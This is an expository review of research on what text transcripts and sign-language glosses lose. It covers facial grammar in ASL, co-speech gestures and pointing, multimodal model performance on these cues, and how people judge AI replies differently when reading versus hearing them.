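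A gloss records signing less fully than a transcript records English speech, although both leave out how the person delivered the sentence. A transcript is in the speaker's own language and keeps the word order and small grammatical words, so another English speaker can read it aloud and produce nearly the same sentence. ASL has no standard written form, so a gloss labels signs with English words, and a signer cannot reconstruct the signing from those labels.

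Glosses, the written labels for signs, leave out much of what even the hands do. A signer can slow down a verb to mean "slowly", point to a place in the air that they earlier assigned to a person, or move a flat hand to show how a car parked. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues cite an estimate that conventional signs, the kind with dictionary entries, can make up less than 60% of signed discourse. Glosses represent the rest poorly, and the researchers point out that a translation program working from glosses can hardly recover this information later.

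### Does a model that sees the face use it?

Many newer translation systems skip the gloss and translate video directly into English. The model then receives the face, at least as pixels, but Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues note that most leading systems have no separate input for expression, brow position, head tilt or posture. Karabüklü and colleagues tested SHuBERT+ByT5, which does process the face separately. It was the only available ASL translation model that met their requirements, which included open weights and training data. Its first part, trained on about 1,000 hours of ASL video, takes in images of each hand, images of the eyes and mouth, and the body's position. The second part writes the English translation, roughly one character at a time.

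The researchers built 1,275 *minimal pairs* of English sentences. The two sentences in each pair differ in one respect, and only one matches the signed video. For a video that means "Are Jen and Joe married?", the mismatched sentence is "Jen and Joe are married." The pairs cover nine phenomena, including numbers and negation. The videos come from the detailed collection described above, which has four signers.

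The test does not ask the model to translate. It measures how unlikely the model finds each prepared sentence after processing the video, a quantity called *surprisal*:

S(sentence) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | earlier characters, video)

Here n is the length of the sentence, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each character xₜ. An improbable sentence has a high surprisal. The model passes an item if the mismatched sentence has the higher surprisal. If the question about Jen and Joe scores 1.2 and the mismatched statement scores 0.9, the model fails. Random guessing would give a score of 50%.

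The researchers then greyed out the eyes and brows, the whole face, the hands or some combination of these, and reran the test to find out which parts of the body the model relied on.

| What the pairs test | Pairs | Everything visible | Eyes and brows hidden | Face hidden | Hands hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 119 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 61% |
| Fingerspelled words | 170 | 78% | 75% | 72% | 49% |
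| Classifiers (handshapes that stand for a kind of thing) | 150 | 63% | 62% | 59% | 51% |
| Wh-questions | 123 | 75% | 74% | 76% | 66% |
| Negative sentences | 104 | 80% | 77% | 77% | 69% |
| Positive sentences | 104 | 65% | 68% | 66% | 34% |
| Conditionals with a cue on the hands | 155 | 70% | 72% | 70% | 56% |
| Conditionals without one | 50 | 68% | 68% | 70% | 60% |
| Statements | 150 | 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
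| Yes/no questions with a cue on the hands | 57 | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Yes/no questions without one | 93 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 15% |

With everything visible, SHuBERT+ByT5 passed 97% of the statements but only about 10 of the 150 yes/no questions, for an average of about 52% over the two groups. This is close to the result of a program that always chose the statement without using the video, which would pass every statement and none of the questions. Hiding the brows changed almost nothing, presumably because the model barely used them.

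The model may favour statements because it can't read raised brows, or because its English component rates statements as so much more likely than questions that brow cues can't change the output. Karabüklü and colleagues report the bias but don't identify its cause, though their figures give some support to the second explanation. Questions with a cue on the hands did no better than the others, even though the model reads hands fairly well elsewhere, and the preference for statements stayed above 80% whatever the researchers hid.

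The model has a similar default for negation. With both the hands and the face hidden, it chose the negative sentence about 70% of the time, whether or not the signer had negated anything. Because this preference persists without the main evidence, it probably comes from the language the model learned to write. The model's training data included a large set of instructional videos, which are unlikely to contain many yes/no questions.

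The two explanations can both be true, and we can't tell them apart from the pass rate. If raised brows made the model judge a question ten times as likely as it otherwise would, but still less likely than the statement, it would still fail the item. Developers could fix this bias fairly easily by correcting for how often the model expects questions, but a model that had never learned what raised brows mean would need better training.

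Some of the other rows are weaker tests of facial grammar than they seem. Each wh-question pair swaps one question word for another, such as "when" for "how", and lowered brows go with both, so the score staying at about 75% without them does not indicate a failing. The conditional pairs swap "if" for "when", and raised brows may not separate these well either, since signers also use their brows to mark topics and other subordinate clauses. The yes/no questions are the clearest test of whether the model uses the face as grammar.

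Greyed-out video is unlike anything in the model's training, which could have distorted the results, so the researchers both retrained and tested the model on video without the face. It passed 9% of one group of yes/no questions and 11% of the other, about as few as before. Wh-questions fell from 75% to 54%, which suggests that the face had helped somewhat during training. But conditionals with a cue on the hands rose from 70% to 89%, and nobody has explained why.

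The usual way to score translations would have missed the failure. BLEURT, a program trained to rate how close a translation is to a human reference, gave the model's own translations an average of 0.52 for yes/no questions marked only by the face and head, and 0.51 for statements. The pair test had given 9% for those questions and 97% for statements. The two methods measure different things, since BLEURT rates what the model writes and the pair test compares two prepared sentences. But a score for the whole sentence is bound to be insensitive to one grammatical feature. For example, when the reference was "Why do you have to move out of San Diego?", the model wrote "Why do you think this is ASL?" BLEURT rightly gave this a low score, although the model had got the "why" right.

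Older results show how translation scores can understate the face's importance. Chaudhary, Xu and Nwogu (2024), in *Cross-Attention Based Influence Model for Manual and Nonmanual Sign Language Analysis*, translated the German weather forecasts with and without facial data. BLEU, which counts runs of words shared with a reference translation, was 9.82 for the hands and body and 9.87 with the face added. Viegas and colleagues found that adding facial data lowered the BLEU score of a system that translated the same forecasts from 11.32 to 10.61. Weather forecasts contain few questions, and BLEU penalizes a missing "heavy" no more than any other missing word. Facial data helped more when the task depended on the face. A model described by Alishzade and Abdullayeva confused the signs TOURIST and TRAVEL in Azerbaijan Sign Language 37% of the time when given only the hands, and 11% with the face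 included.

Karabüklü and colleagues tested only one open model with four signers, which is too little to show how well AI systems in general read signed questions. They did not test large commercial models that accept video, which may do better. Their test pairs are public, so developers who can obtain their model's probabilities can run the same check. Developers who rely on BLEURT or BLEU alone could release a system without noticing that it turns deaf users' questions into statements.

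### When grammar looks like emotion

Surprise raises the brows, as do yes/no questions in many sign languages, while anger and ASL wh-questions lower them. Kimmelman and colleagues asked signers to produce each sentence neutrally, with surprise and with anger, and found that both emotion and grammar moved the brows. They also describe two earlier studies with conflicting results. In Dutch Sign Language, the brows tended to be lowered when grammar and emotion had opposite effects. In ASL, Traci Weast found that emotion largely determined average brow height, so height no longer reliably distinguished statements from questions. Brow movement over the course of the sentence still did, but someone judging from a single frame would miss it.

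Software trained to recognize emotion in the faces of hearing people does badly with signers. In *Emotion Recognition in Signers*, Funakoshi and Zhu (2025) had two deaf actors perform 78 sentences in Japanese Sign Language, each in seven emotional states including neutral. A classifier trained on non-signers was right 7.41% of the time, about half the rate of random guessing. Further training on televised British Sign Language, with emotion labels that a program had derived from the subtitles, raised its accuracy to 15.11%, barely better than chance.

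The researchers then gave the retrained classifier only the two seconds after the signing had stopped, when the face no longer expressed grammar. Accuracy rose to 23.17%. Two seconds taken at random gave 15.20%, so the shorter clip doesn't explain the gain. The result fits the idea that facial grammar makes emotion harder to read. But the actors had been told to stay still after each sentence, and they may have held the emotion more clearly once their hands were at rest.

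People do much better. One of the actors judged 70 of the other's clips and scored 77.78 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed and false labels, while a non-signer scored 57.85. A hearing viewer who doesn't sign can evidently read a good deal of emotion from a signer, though less than another signer can.

Hearing viewers may tend to read signing as more negative than it is. In *EmoSign* (Chua, Fang and colleagues, 2025), three deaf ASL signers labelled the emotions in 200 short clips. A hearing member of the research team who was not fluent in ASL labelled the same clips without captions, and tended to see neutral signing as negative and positive signing as neutral. That is only one person, but *EmoSign* cites earlier evidence that hearing non-signers often mistake grammatical expressions for negative emotion. AI models given only the video made different mistakes. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL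 leaned towards positive answers, while AffectGPT, a model built to recognise emotion, labelled every clip neutral. Some of Qwen2.5-VL's answers stated that the content of the signing "cannot be determined without audio".

English captions helped the models considerably. GPT-4o's score for telling positive, neutral and negative clips apart rose from about 24 to 77 out of 100, compared with 58 for the hearing viewer. Part of this gain arose because Chua and colleagues had picked clips whose captions were strongly positive or negative. They also had the impression that the models classified each clip from its caption and then looked for gestures to support that classification. Such a model would be of little use for a caption like "The girl fell", whose wording is itself in doubt.

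Two other experiments suggest that hearing people read facial expressions better than this implies. In *Moving Faces* (2006), hearing participants sorted moving ASL facial expressions into categories more accurately than deaf signers did. *Production and Comprehension of Prosodic Markers in Sign Language Imperatives* describes an experiment by Kuhn and Chemla in which non-signers saw familiar gestures, such as rubbing the fingers together for money, paired with different faces. The non-signers matched the faces to a statement, a question or a command more often than chance. The task probably explains much of the difference. Viewers who can choose "question" as an answer may recognise one, while viewers who can choose only emotions have to call a lowered brow something like annoyance. A system that counted frowns as complaints would make the same error whenever a deaf user asked "where" or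 "why".

### Whose judgments, and on whose terms?

To collect preference data in a sign language, deaf people would need to sign requests to an AI system and then judge its replies. The datasets above do not contain such judgments. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues list 27 sign language datasets, all of them collections of signs or signed sentences with glosses, translations or both. Their review covers translation, however, so it might not include records of people comparing an assistant's replies. *Emotion Recognition in Sign Language Conversation* (2026) comes somewhat closer to an assistant's situation because it is about whole exchanges rather than isolated clips, but an emotion label does not record which of two answers someone preferred.

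Existing video would be a poor substitute for real requests. The signers in How2Sign translated English instructional videos with subtitles on screen, and five of the 11 were hearing. Much of the video in the largest collections comes from television interpreters, who work under time pressure and may follow the spoken language more closely than deaf people do when signing to each other. A system trained on these interpreters could understand a signed weather report but misread a deaf person's question.

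Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, a team of deaf and hearing researchers, describe what deaf communities and researchers have asked for. They take the principle "nothing about us without us" to mean that deaf people should have real authority from the outset, by leading projects, sitting on advisory boards or working as paid consultants. Consulting a few users at the end would not be enough. They also want a wider range of deaf people involved, including deafblind signers and people from ethnic minorities. *Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation* (2025) reviews earlier translation projects and repeatedly notes that no deaf people took part.

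Consent is harder to arrange for signing than for text. A developer can delete a voice recording and keep the words, but removing the face from a signing video removes part of the language, so Duarte and colleagues could not hide the signers' identities. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues call for consent in a sign language as well as in writing, clear limits on reuse, fair pay, and an explicit policy on whether anyone may turn a contributor's face and signing into an avatar. Researchers in Kenya partly avoided the problem by converting 20,000 videos into anonymous moving stick figures, according to Alishzade and Abdullayeva. This protects the signers, but it keeps the grammar only if the figures have eyebrows and mouths that move as the signers' did.

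If the assistant also replies in sign, somebody has to judge the signing. Researchers often have a program translate the generated signing back into text, then compare the result with the original. Like a transcript, this text leaves out the face, so the comparison ignores it. Human judges are better, but Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues report that the field has no agreed standard for how well a judge must sign, and that deaf signers, interpreters and linguists may look for different things.

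## What do gestures and facial signals add to spoken words?

When a speaker says "Put that there" and points, a transcript of the words doesn't show what to move or where to put it. A gloss of signing at least records which signs the hands made, but a transcript of speech omits the hands. Often this makes no difference, because the speaker's hands were still or only kept time with the voice. How much is lost depends on the kind of gesture and on whether the words already express the same thing.

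### From pointing to thumbs-up

The psychologist David McNeill divided the gestures people make while speaking into four types, and *When Our Hands Help Us Understand* (Dargue, Sweller and Jones, 2019) gives examples of each. A *deictic* gesture points at an object, event or direction. An *iconic* gesture depicts something concrete, as when a speaker raises a fist to the shoulder while saying "the boy picked up the bucket". A *metaphoric* gesture depicts something abstract, as when a student sweeps a hand upwards to show that their grades have improved. A *beat* gesture is a rhythmic flick that stresses a word without depicting anything.

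Iconic gestures often specify a size, path or manner that the sentence leaves open. In an example from *The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition*, a speaker says "The batter hit the ball" while tracing a high arc with one hand. Listeners who see the arc may later report that the batter hit a fly ball, although the speaker didn't say so in words. Someone who says "I got the lid off" can show how with a twist or a sharp pull.

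McNeill's four types leave out conventional gestures such as the thumbs-up, which people in a community understand without speech. He placed conventional gestures on a scale he called Kendon's continuum, after the gesture researcher Adam Kendon. It runs from spontaneous gestures, which mean little without the words, through conventional gestures to sign languages. If a colleague answers "Shall I send it?" with a thumbs-up, the transcript omits the whole answer, but a transcriber can restore it by adding the note "thumbs up".

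A reader of that note also needs to know where the conversation took place, because gestures mean different things in different countries. *Mind the Gesture* (2025) describes a dataset of 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries, with each pair annotated for how offensive the gesture is in that country. Vision-language models, which process both images and text, tended to default to American meanings, even for something as common as wishing someone luck, and often suggested gestures that were inappropriate for the country.

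Iconic gestures are harder to write down because they have no standard form. In *Recognizing Co-Speech Gestures in-the-Wild*, Hegde, Prajwal and Zisserman (2026) found that people who say "spiral" may trace the shape with one hand or both, vertically or horizontally. Nearly all the gestures they studied began before the matching word, and most ended after it, so a video clip covering only the word would miss part of the movement.

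*Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026), a paper about how speech and gesture together convey spatial information, summarises McNeill's and Kendon's wider views. McNeill held that speech and gesture form a single system for expressing thought, and Kendon held that gesture conveys communicative intent in its own right. On either view, a word-for-word transcript of "The batter hit the ball" leaves out part of what the speaker meant.

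### How much listeners gain

*GIVE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the anthropologist Ray Birdwhistell's estimate that words convey only 30% to 35% of the meaning in face-to-face interaction. Like Mehrabian's 93%, a single figure is not much use for judging a transcript, because the amount of meaning lost depends on the sentence. A transcript of "Put that there" leaves out both the object and the destination, while a transcript of "The meeting is at nine on Tuesday" loses almost nothing, even if the speaker gestured a lot.

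In *When do gestures communicate?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 63 samples, Autumn Hostetter found that people understood a message moderately better with gestures than without. A moderate benefit is conventionally about half a standard deviation, which means the average listener who saw the gestures would do better than about 69% of those who only heard the speech. Gestures helped more when they depicted physical actions rather than abstract topics, and when they added something to the words. Children gained more than adults.

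Dargue and colleagues report, from a meta-analysis of 83 samples, that gestures can help even when they repeat the words. A redundant gesture may hold a listener's attention or help them with a word they missed. A reader can reread the sentence instead, so Hostetter's average probably overstates how much content a transcript loses. The benefit also varies widely. In one experiment that Dargue and colleagues include, gestures improved preschool children's recall by 0.68 standard deviations and adults' by only 0.02. Researchers kept their staff from knowing each participant's condition in only one of the 83 studies, so some of the benefit may come from the staff's expectations.

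People can take in a gesture without noticing it. *The Role of Gesture in Communication and Cognition* describes how interviewers can mislead an eyewitness by asking "What was the man wearing?" while miming a hat. A transcript would show a fair, open question. This influence has limits. In the experiments in *Bidirectional effects of speech and gesture*, a gesture depicting a less usual reading of a metaphor made people choose that reading more often, but they still chose the usual one most of the time.

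How often this matters depends on how often people make such gestures. *The role of iconic gestures and mouth movements in face-to-face communication* reports iconic gestures in 20% of utterances when pairs of adults talked about a set of objects. Hegde and colleagues examined about 162,000 clips from lectures, talk shows and interviews, in which people said a word that lends itself to gesture and visibly moved their hands. Only 12% of the clips contained a gesture that depicted the word, with 68% for "bye" and 1% for "look". But their annotators looked for gestures that matched a word, so they could have missed gestures like the batter's arc, which adds information that no spoken word expresses.

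Ghaleb, Wong and Kobrock (2026), in *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue*, measured more directly what gestures add to a transcript. They used recordings of 45 pairs of Dutch speakers on audio or video calls. One person described one of 16 invented, nameless objects, and the other had to pick it out. The researchers trained small classifiers to identify the object at moments when the speaker gestured. The classifiers were right 43.8% of the time using the translated words alone, 20.4% using the movements alone and 46.1% using both, compared with 5.9% for guessing.

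The average gain of about two points is small because the words alone were often sufficient. In the quarter of cases where the text classifier's confidence was lowest, adding the gesture raised accuracy from 18.8% to 25.7%. In the half where its confidence was highest, the gesture slightly lowered accuracy. When the researchers substituted a gesture the same speaker had made for a different object, the combined classifier did worse than one using words alone, so the gain came from what the gesture depicted.

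Speakers gestured about as often on audio-only calls as when they could see each other, but their gestures were about three points less informative. Some gestures probably help the speaker think and aren't meant for anyone else. The words were no more informative on audio-only calls, which suggests that speakers did not describe the objects more fully to make up for not being seen. People who talk to a voice assistant may not either. Over six rounds, accuracy from the words rose from 36.4% to 56.9% as the pairs settled on names for the objects, and gestures became less common. Leaving out gestures, like leaving out tone of voice, is therefore likely to lose the most information in an opening request.

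### What children show before they can say it

The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues have studied children whose gestures express something their words do not. *Gestures can help children learn mathematics* describes a task with two equal rows of checkers. An adult spreads one row out and asks whether the rows still have the same number. One child answers that the top row has more because "you moved them", but as he speaks he points to the first checker in each row, then the second in each row, and so on. Pairing the checkers this way is an important step towards the right answer.

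Goldin-Meadow and colleagues call this a *gesture-speech mismatch*, and children who produce one are often ready to learn the problem. According to *Integrating Embodied Cognition and Information Processing*, Perry and colleagues gave children aged 9 to 12 problems of this kind and harder ones about the two sides of an equation. Mismatches were more common on the harder problems, and their number and type indicated how ready each child was.

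The child probably isn't trying to tell the adult anything by pairing the checkers, so the gesture doesn't show intent in Grice's strict sense, but it still affects which reply is best. A teacher or an AI tutor working only from the transcript might reasonably start again with counting. Someone who saw the gesture could ask the child what he just matched up, and he might then correct himself.

### Brows and gaze in spoken conversation

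Hearing people also use their faces to show what a sentence is for. "They changed their hair colour", for example, can be a statement or a question. *Facilitating question identification through natural intensity eyebrow movements in virtual avatars* cites a series of experiments in which frowns and raised brows made spoken questions easier to recognise. *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction* distinguishes these *facial gestures*, which are part of the conversation, from involuntary expressions of emotion, such as fear at the sight of a spider.

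*Specific facial signals associate with categories of social actions conveyed through questions* compares 12 facial signals across eight kinds of question in Dutch conversations. Speakers often raised or lowered their brows when they asked someone to repeat or clarify something, as in "What?" or "Who?". They often raised their brows with "Oh really?" and looked away when talking to themselves, as in "Now where are my keys?" A person who looks away may not want an answer, but a voice assistant that has only the words would probably give one.

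These links are looser in speech than in signing. In ASL, lowered brows can be all that makes MIDDLE NAME YOU a question, but a Dutch speaker can ask "What?" with a still face. The same facial movement also has several uses. Nota, Trujillo and Holler (2021), in *Facial Signals and Social Actions in Multimodal Face-to-Face Interaction*, cite research that links frowns both to requests for clarification and to speakers who are about to raise a problem. Smiles can signal irony, especially with a direct gaze. Dutch signers also vary in how they use their brows, so the difference is one of degree, but a transcriber who notes only "frowns" records much less about a spoken question than about a signed one.

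### Can AI models follow a pointing finger?

Smart glasses and robots can give an AI model video as well as words. In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models on real and simulated pictures in which the wearer points at something and asks a question such as "How do I use this?" *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026) describes a similar test with 672 questions about short videos. Hegde and colleagues had models choose which of 100 words a speaker was depicting. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a person pointed at a peach, a mango or a carrot, and a robot had to pick it up and place it in the person's open palm.

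| Test | Guessing | Without help | With help | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, questions about pictures | 30% | 61% (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 78% | Training on simulated pointing |
| *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, questions about videos | 26% | 63% (InternVL3-14B) | 68% | Training, plus the hand's position in 3D |
| Hegde and colleagues, naming the word | 1% | 14% (Gemini 3.5) | 18% (a different model) | A model built for gesture |
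| Liu and colleagues, moving to the right object | 33% | 47% (π0.5) | 87% | A line drawn from the fingertip, plus a description of the gesture |

People scored 95.9% on the test by Li and colleagues, while the best commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 62.7%. The models' most common errors were choosing the object nearest the finger in the picture and ignoring the gesture. In one case, a user pointed at a white jacket, but their finger appeared closer to a brown one, and both models tested got it wrong. Training on simulated pictures improved results on real ones, which suggests that the models had seen too few examples of pointing.

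To understand "Put that there", a listener needs to see two pointing gestures in the right order. In *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, GPT-5 correctly answered 75.6% of questions about a single pointed-at object but only 53.6% of those about several gestures in sequence. Sequences weren't harder for every model. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered 67.9% of the sequence questions and 63.7% of the single-object ones.

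The robot results reflect more than a failure to understand gestures. Without help, the robot completed none of its 30 handovers, but it had grasped the right object only twice, so it rarely had anything to hand over. With help, it completed 80%. Naming a word from hand gestures alone is also harder than what listeners usually do, because listeners hear the word too. Some words, such as "little" and "small", also have gestures that look much the same.

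Ghaleb and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL the transcripts from their object game together with eight frames of each gesture. The smaller version identified 12.85% of the objects with the transcript alone and 12.80% with both. After training on the game, it could now identify 16.9% from gestures alone, but with the transcript it scored about 52.5% whether or not it also saw the gestures. The researchers suspect that models with strong training on text ignore the gestures. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than those in these tests, which may do better.

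### One instruction, four possible actions

Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot, "Put the mug over there." There are two identical mugs, one on the table and one by the sink, and two sensible places to put one, the shelf and the dishwasher. The transcript fits four actions. If they are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits, and the user removes it by pointing at the mug by the sink and then at the dishwasher. The user could have specified the mug and the destination in words, but *DeicticVLA* (2026) notes that describing one object among several similar ones is a burden on the user.

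One robot replies, "I'll put the mug by the sink in the dishwasher." Another replies, "Which mug do you mean, and where should it go?" An annotator who has seen the video would prefer the first reply, because the user has already answered both questions. An annotator with only the transcript would probably prefer the second, because the first robot would seem to have made up the sink and the dishwasher, and asking is sensible when an instruction fits four actions. Even if this annotator judges carefully, their preference counts against the reply that matched what the user meant.

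If the second robot had instead offered to put the mug from the table on the shelf, the annotator would have no reason to prefer either reply and would choose almost at random. Errors from such choices tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but the preference for the clarifying question would remain because most annotators without the video would share it. A short note in the transcript, such as "points at the mug by the sink, then at the dishwasher", would correct both judgments.

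## Do people judge the same answer alike when they hear it and when they read it?

An annotator who saw a user point at a mug has more information than one who only read "Put the mug over there", so the two may well prefer different replies. Broukhim and colleagues tested whether judgments also differ when the information is the same. One group of people read AI replies and another group heard the same replies. The two groups preferred the same reply for 53 of 100 prompts, barely more than expected by chance. But two groups of readers would also have disagreed about many of these replies, so the figure overstates the effect of the medium.

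### One hundred conversations, read and heard

The researchers drew 100 exchanges from PRISM, the dataset in which people rated the replies in their own conversations. Each exchange had two replies from language models. The researchers left out conversations that PRISM's designers had steered towards values or controversial topics, and took a quarter of the exchanges from those in which one reply was much longer than the other. The speech synthesiser Kokoro then read all 200 replies aloud in one clear, fairly neutral female voice.

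They recruited 106 people in the United States and kept the 94 who passed an attention check, 48 readers and 46 listeners. Everyone read the earlier conversation and the latest prompt on screen. They then read or heard the two replies one after the other, rated each on the same slider as in PRISM, and chose a winner or a tie. Each person judged 20 exchanges, so every reply received about nine ratings in each medium. Listeners had to play each reply to the end once and could then replay it. They took 136 seconds per exchange, against 79 for readers, but did not find the task any harder.

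### How reliable is a panel of nine?

The researchers measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the replies rather than from the raters or from chance:

ICC = V_replies / (V_replies + V_raters + V_rest)

Each V is a variance. If everyone gave a reply the same score, the ICC would be 1, and if the scores had nothing to do with the replies, it would be 0. For a single rating it was .31 in audio and .24 in text, so most of the variation had little to do with the reply. Averaging the ratings of k people cancels much of the rest:

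ICC of the average = k · ICC / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC)

With about nine raters, reliability is .81 for audio and .74 for text. With three, it is about .58 and .49. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that audio ratings are about as reliable as text ratings, and that a single rating is poor evidence in either medium.

### What listeners weighed differently

Listeners gave scores about six points higher than readers overall and needed a smaller difference to declare a winner. When listeners picked a winner, their two scores differed by 27.9 points on average, compared with 41.7 for readers. A developer who uses a fixed cut-off to turn ratings into preferences could therefore discard a larger share of listeners' choices. If only gaps of 30 points or more count, over half of the winners picked by listeners become ties, compared with fewer than half of those picked by readers.

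Readers and listeners both gave longer replies higher scores. For each standard deviation of extra length, scores were 4.9 points higher among readers and 3.5 points higher among listeners, and the difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant (p = .045). Both groups also rated whichever reply came second about 2.6 points higher. The researchers varied the order between raters, so this order bias largely cancels out in the averages. A developer who records only which reply won can't correct for it afterwards.

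The most extreme reversals suggest how the medium changes judgments. Asked for an interesting fact about fish, one model gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers scored the three facts higher, 82 to 48, while listeners scored the single fact higher, 91 to 58. In another case, a user wanted something lighter to watch, and one reply followed a reasonable suggestion with an invented continuation of the conversation. Readers, who could skip the extra text, scored that reply 68 and the other 66. Listeners, who had to hear all of it, scored that reply 34 and the other 75.

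Listeners can also miss faults. When a user asked for a six-month wrestling storyline, one reply crowned the champion after three months and broke off in the middle. Readers marked it down, but listeners preferred it, and one listener wrote that it told a much better story. Checking a plot's structure is harder by ear. In *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), eight annotators answered questions about image descriptions 15 seconds faster and 6.38% more accurately when they read the descriptions than when they heard them, even though they replayed the audio versions 2.2 times on average.

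Raters' written comments loosely fit these examples. Listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, while readers favored "detail" and "give". Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners think more about whether a reply serves the person who asked. This is plausible, but word counts are weak evidence for it.

Readers and listeners disagreed about the winner for 83% of the 12 follow-up requests, compared with 36% of the 25 factual questions. These samples are small, and the type of prompt did not significantly predict how much the medium mattered. If the difference is real, it may be because everyone saw the earlier turns on screen. A reader could compare a reply with them line by line, while a listener had to remember the reply or replay the clip.

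### Would two groups of readers have agreed?

The 53% needs a comparison: how often would two panels pick the same winner if both had read the replies, or both had heard them? If the gaps between replies follow a bell curve, and the gaps that two panels find have a correlation of ρ, then

P(same winner) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

The panels agree half the time if there is no correlation and always agree if the correlation is perfect. Setting ρ to the reliabilities of .74 and .81 gives about 76% agreement for two panels of readers and 80% for two panels of listeners. The 53% looks very low next to those figures.

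However, the ICC measures how consistently a panel scores replies across all 200. Some prompts received two good replies and others two poor ones. These differences between prompts raise the ICC but don't help anyone choose between two replies to the same prompt.

For 30 of the prompts, Broukhim and colleagues measured agreement on winners more directly, by repeatedly splitting each group of raters into random halves. The halves agreed on 54% of the winners among readers and 56% among listeners. Each half had only four or five ratings per reply. Combining the two formulas above suggests that full panels would have agreed on about 58% of the winners among readers and 61% among listeners.

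These 30 prompts were harder than average, with reliabilities of only .45 for text and .66 for audio. Over all 100 prompts, two panels in the same medium would probably agree more often than on these 30, but less often than the 76% to 80% calculated from the ICC. The 53% comes from only 100 prompts, so it could be off by about ten points either way. Readers and listeners probably agreed less than two panels of readers would have, but these data don't show how much less.

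Near-ties are a large part of the problem. On the same 30 prompts, raters called about a third of the comparisons ties. Individual ratings also varied so much that the gap between two panel averages has a standard error of roughly ten points. If nine readers rate one reply five points above another on average, a different nine could easily prefer the other reply. A single rating matched its own panel's winner only about 60% of the time, even though it counted toward that panel's average.

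Agreement between readers and listeners rises well above 53% when only clear preferences count, though this leaves fewer prompts to compare. They mostly agreed when one reply was plainly better and differed over less clear cases. If a tie in one medium and a winner in the other counts as a disagreement, agreement falls at first as the cut-off for a clear preference rises, and stops falling only when the cut-off reaches about ten points.

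The sizes of the gaps are better evidence that the medium matters. For a typical prompt, the gap between the two replies differed by 13 points between readers and listeners, whereas chance differences between panels would produce roughly 9. Broukhim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of the medium from this noise. They estimated that the effect has a standard deviation of 12.9 points across prompts, and a model without it fits clearly worse (p < .001). On that estimate, hearing the replies instead of reading them shifts the gap by more than 13 points for about a third of prompts, which can reverse a modest preference but usually not a strong one.

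### More expressive voices

The main experiment used one voice, so the researchers repeated the audio part with three other voices on 30 prompts. They measured expressiveness by how much the pitch varied.

| How people received the replies | Variation in pitch (semitones) | Words per minute | Average gap when declaring a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | – | 41.4 |
| Kokoro, original female voice | 2.8 | 158 | 29.3 |
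| Kokoro, male voice | 4.1 | 144 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-TTS, female voice | 3.0 | 131 | 26.1 |
| Chatterbox | 5.4 | 200 | 36.7 |

Listeners to the male voice and the second female voice also declared winners on smaller gaps than readers did, so the effect is not limited to one voice. The result for Chatterbox, the most expressive voice, is unclear. Its listeners did not differ significantly from either the readers or the original listeners, and each new voice had only 15 to 17 raters. Chatterbox was also the fastest voice, so expressiveness may not explain the larger gap. Poor sound is an unlikely explanation, since listeners rated its quality as highly as the original's.

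The weaker length bias may also depend on the voice. On these 30 prompts, readers scored answers 5.3 points higher for each standard deviation of extra length, while listeners scored them 6.7 points higher with Chatterbox and 1.8 points higher with the male voice. There were so few raters that these differences could be due to chance, but they are still a reason not to rely on audio ratings to correct length bias.

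In another variation, listeners heard the earlier conversation as well as the replies. When the user and the assistant had different voices, the average gap was 29.1 points. That was close to the readers' 31.9 on the same prompts and well above the 19.0 for people who read the conversation and then heard the replies. When one voice spoke both parts, the gap was only 16.5, but nearly half of those listeners barely used the rating scale. Switching between reading and listening may therefore explain part of the original difference.

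None of these variations tests whether a transcript loses a speaker's intent, because there was no original tone of voice to lose. Users typed the prompts, and language models wrote the replies before a synthesiser added intonation. The experiment shows that people judge some replies differently when they hear them than when they read them, but not whether an annotator who hears a reproachful "You're leaving already" would choose a better reply than one who reads it.

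### Recordings of real speakers

*MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) compares how people judge natural recordings and their transcripts, though the task was to detect sarcasm, not to choose between AI replies. People judged whether statements from German satirical television were sarcastic, and each person had only the transcript, the sound or the silent picture for a given statement. On the 155 statements that viewers with both sound and picture had labelled unanimously, readers scored 86.1 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed and false labels. Listeners scored 87.9, and people with only the picture scored 68.6.

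Hearing the voice helped much less here than in the experiment with students' e-mails, in which readers could barely tell sarcastic statements from serious ones. The German statements averaged 23 words and came from programmes known for sarcasm, so the words alone probably revealed much of the sarcasm. But listeners agreed more than readers did, with a kappa of .68 versus .53 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Hearing the speaker may therefore make labels more consistent even when it hardly improves their accuracy.

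Carrier Management (2015) describes an older experiment that comes closer to rating an answer. MBA students recorded pitches to the company they most wanted to work for, and evaluators watched the video, listened to the audio or read a transcript. The candidates seemed more thoughtful and intelligent to evaluators who heard them than to those who read the transcript. These candidates were speaking their own words, so their intonation could convey what they meant. However, the evaluators were judging the person, and a candidate can sound intelligent without giving a better answer.

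Missing sound can also bias judgments in one direction. In *Sound is essential for observers to accurately assess unsuccessful conversations*, Nicoras, Fischer and colleagues (2026) played people two-minute excerpts from group conversations that the participants themselves had rated. Without sound, observers rated the unsuccessful conversations too highly, apparently because they relied on signs such as smiles. Observers who had sound but no picture didn't. Muting a video removes the words as well as the tone, so the result doesn't show what a transcript would lose.

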